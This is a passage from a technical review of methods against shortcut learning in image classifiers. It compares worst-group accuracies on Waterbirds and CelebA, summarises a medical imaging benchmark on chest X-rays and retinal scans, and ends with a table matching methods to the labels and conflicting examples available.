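SupER loses less than five points. Liu and colleagues trained ERM on the birds with the backgrounds removed and got 83.0% on the fully correlated version, so SupER comes close to what a classifier can do without the background. CLIP probably accounts for much of this result, since replacing "dog" with the vaguer "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points on average on a set of dog photographs. The VAE seems to contribute too, since accuracy on another set of dog photographs rose with a moderate β and fell at higher values. The approach requires the shortcut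 and the core feature to lie in different parts of the image, and CLIP must be able to recognise the object, so it may not carry over to hospital marks on X-rays.

### Results with conflicting examples

The ranking changes once the training set contains conflicting examples. The worst-group accuracies below are from Garg and colleagues, who measured those for their own method and took the rest from earlier papers. All the networks started from ImageNet weights.

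| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

JTT reaches 81.1% on the task where it scored 28.3% in Yang and colleagues' comparison. LfF also rises, to 77.2% in Pal and colleagues' table for pretrained networks. These runs had both conflicting examples and a pretrained network, so the scores don't separate their effects. They do show that Chroma-VAE's 54.4% applies to fully correlated data, not to CelebA in general.

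On simple images, group-robust training can work with very few conflicting examples. Garg and colleagues also list results for coloured digits in five classes, where colour matched the class in 99.5% of 54,000 training images and the conflicting groups had about 13 images each. Worst-group accuracy was 0% with ERM, 74.5% with JTT and 78.5% with Group DRO.

ExMap and neural classification trees use no group labels, even for tuning, so Chroma-VAE loses one of its main advantages when compared with them. ExMap clusters a trained classifier's heatmaps and treats the clusters as groups. Garg and colleagues' neural classification trees send the images that a classifier gets wrong to a separate branch with its own classifier. On Waterbirds, the branch for difficult landbirds received 82% of the landbirds pictured over water. Both methods still depend on examples in which the core and spurious features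 conflict, because without them there is no second group to find.

Differences of a few points on Waterbirds are now weak evidence that one method is better than another. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ERM trained on birds without backgrounds scores 85.6% on the worst group, which is lower than JTT, Group DRO and DFR on the full images. Liu and colleagues suggest that researchers have fitted their methods to this benchmark. The 85.6% may also be too low as a reference, since removing the backgrounds does not correct the shortage of waterbirds.

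Chew and Wang's experiments are a more even comparison, because they ran all the methods themselves, from random weights and on the same images. They measured accuracy on all test images that conflict with the shortcut, so the scores are higher than worst-group accuracy would be. Averaged over the six datasets, ERM scored 71%, JTT 73%, the two forms of group balancing 80% and 81%, DFR 82%, Group DRO 82%, and their own attention module 84%.

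JTT's small gain suggests that the large gains elsewhere depend on pretraining or careful tuning. The next four methods score similarly, which suggests that having group labels matters more than which of these methods uses them. Discarding images until the groups are equal in size requires no new algorithm and scores within two points of Group DRO.

### A benchmark on medical images

None of these comparisons tests a split code against balancing when both have the same labels. Sarah Müller and Philipp Berens did so for medical images in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (February 2026). Besides the digits with thin or thick strokes described earlier, they used two medical datasets:

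- **Chest X-rays.** The task is to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut is the patient's sex. The source dataset has about 100,000 training images from 40,000 patients.
- **Retinal scans.** The task is to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina. The shortcut is an artificial filter that removes a narrow band of spatial frequencies, in imitation of a scanner artefact.

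The training set drawn from each dataset had balanced labels, and the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. Testing used the original test set, a balanced one, and one with the correlation between shortcut and label reversed. Each score is an average over five training runs on different parts of the data, and no patient's images appear in both the training and validation parts.

The models have no decoder, only an encoder that turns an image into four numbers, two for each part of the code. One part has to predict the diagnosis and the other the shortcut, so every method uses labels for both. (Müller and Berens call the diagnosis part z1 and the shortcut part z2, the reverse of the usage here.) Rebalancing draws images from the rare groups more often. The adversarial method trains a single code so that a second classifier can't predict the shortcut from it. The remaining methods penalise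 dependence between the two parts.

The AUC columns are for the reversed test sets. The leakage columns show how accurately the nearest-neighbour probe predicts the shortcut from the kept part, where 50% means no detectable leakage.

| Method | AUC, digits | AUC, X-rays | AUC, retina | Leakage, digits | Leakage, X-rays | Leakage, retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 80% | 85% | 84% |
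| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 52% | 50% | 54% |
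| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| MMD, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 98% | 60% | 96% |

On the X-rays, ERM's AUC is 0.46 once the correlation reverses, slightly worse than chance. Rebalancing alone raises it to 0.84. Adding a distance correlation penalty brings it to 0.85, but that further gain is much smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty without rebalancing reaches only 0.49.

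Funke and colleagues described a conflict between independence and correlated features that can explain this failure. Rebalancing removes the correlation, so the model can then satisfy both the penalty and the label losses.

The mutual information penalty is an exception because it worked without rebalancing. On the unbalanced data, a kept part that detects effusion must still correlate with the part for sex, so this penalty can't have reached zero either. The benchmark doesn't show why the penalty still helped. Training with it on the digits took 501 minutes, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing and 1 for rebalancing alone.

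The results on the retinal scans are the best argument for splitting the code even when labels are available. Rebalancing reached an AUC of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between runs. With the distance correlation penalty, the AUC was 0.98 and hardly differed between runs. The penalty also removed nearly all the leakage, as it did on the digits.

How much these methods help depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. On the digits, no method clearly beat ERM until the two matched more than 85% of the time. At 98%, the best methods improved the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30 on the digits and by up to 0.5 on the retinal scans. On the X-rays, gains appeared at weaker correlations, from about 70%.

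The benchmark doesn't include a VAE, so it doesn't show whether a decoder would help. It shows that an encoder can separate the two features without reconstructing the image, given labels for the shortcut and 5% conflicting examples. Müller and Berens controlled only one shortcut at a time, and they warn that a model may switch to another one when the first stops working.

### Matching the method to the data

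The table lists the best-supported method for each combination of labels and conflicting examples. It omits JTT because DFR can use the same group-labelled validation images and scored higher in both Garg and colleagues' table and Chew and Wang's experiments.

| Conflicting examples in training | Labels for the spurious feature | Method | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few hundred | All training images | Group balancing, with a distance correlation penalty if leakage matters | AUC of 0.84 to 0.98 on reversed medical data |
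| At least a few hundred | Held-out images only, with every group present | Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | Worst group 92.1% on Waterbirds, 86.9% on CelebA |
| At least a few hundred | None | A method that infers the groups, such as ExMap | Worst group 92.5% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA |
| None | None, but one word describes the object and the shortcut lies elsewhere in the image | SupER | Worst group 79.7% on fully correlated Waterbirds |
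| None | None, and the shortcut is simple | SITAR, or Chroma-VAE with nearest neighbours | SITAR: 70.3% on reversed digit colours; Chroma-VAE: worst group 73.8% on dominoes |
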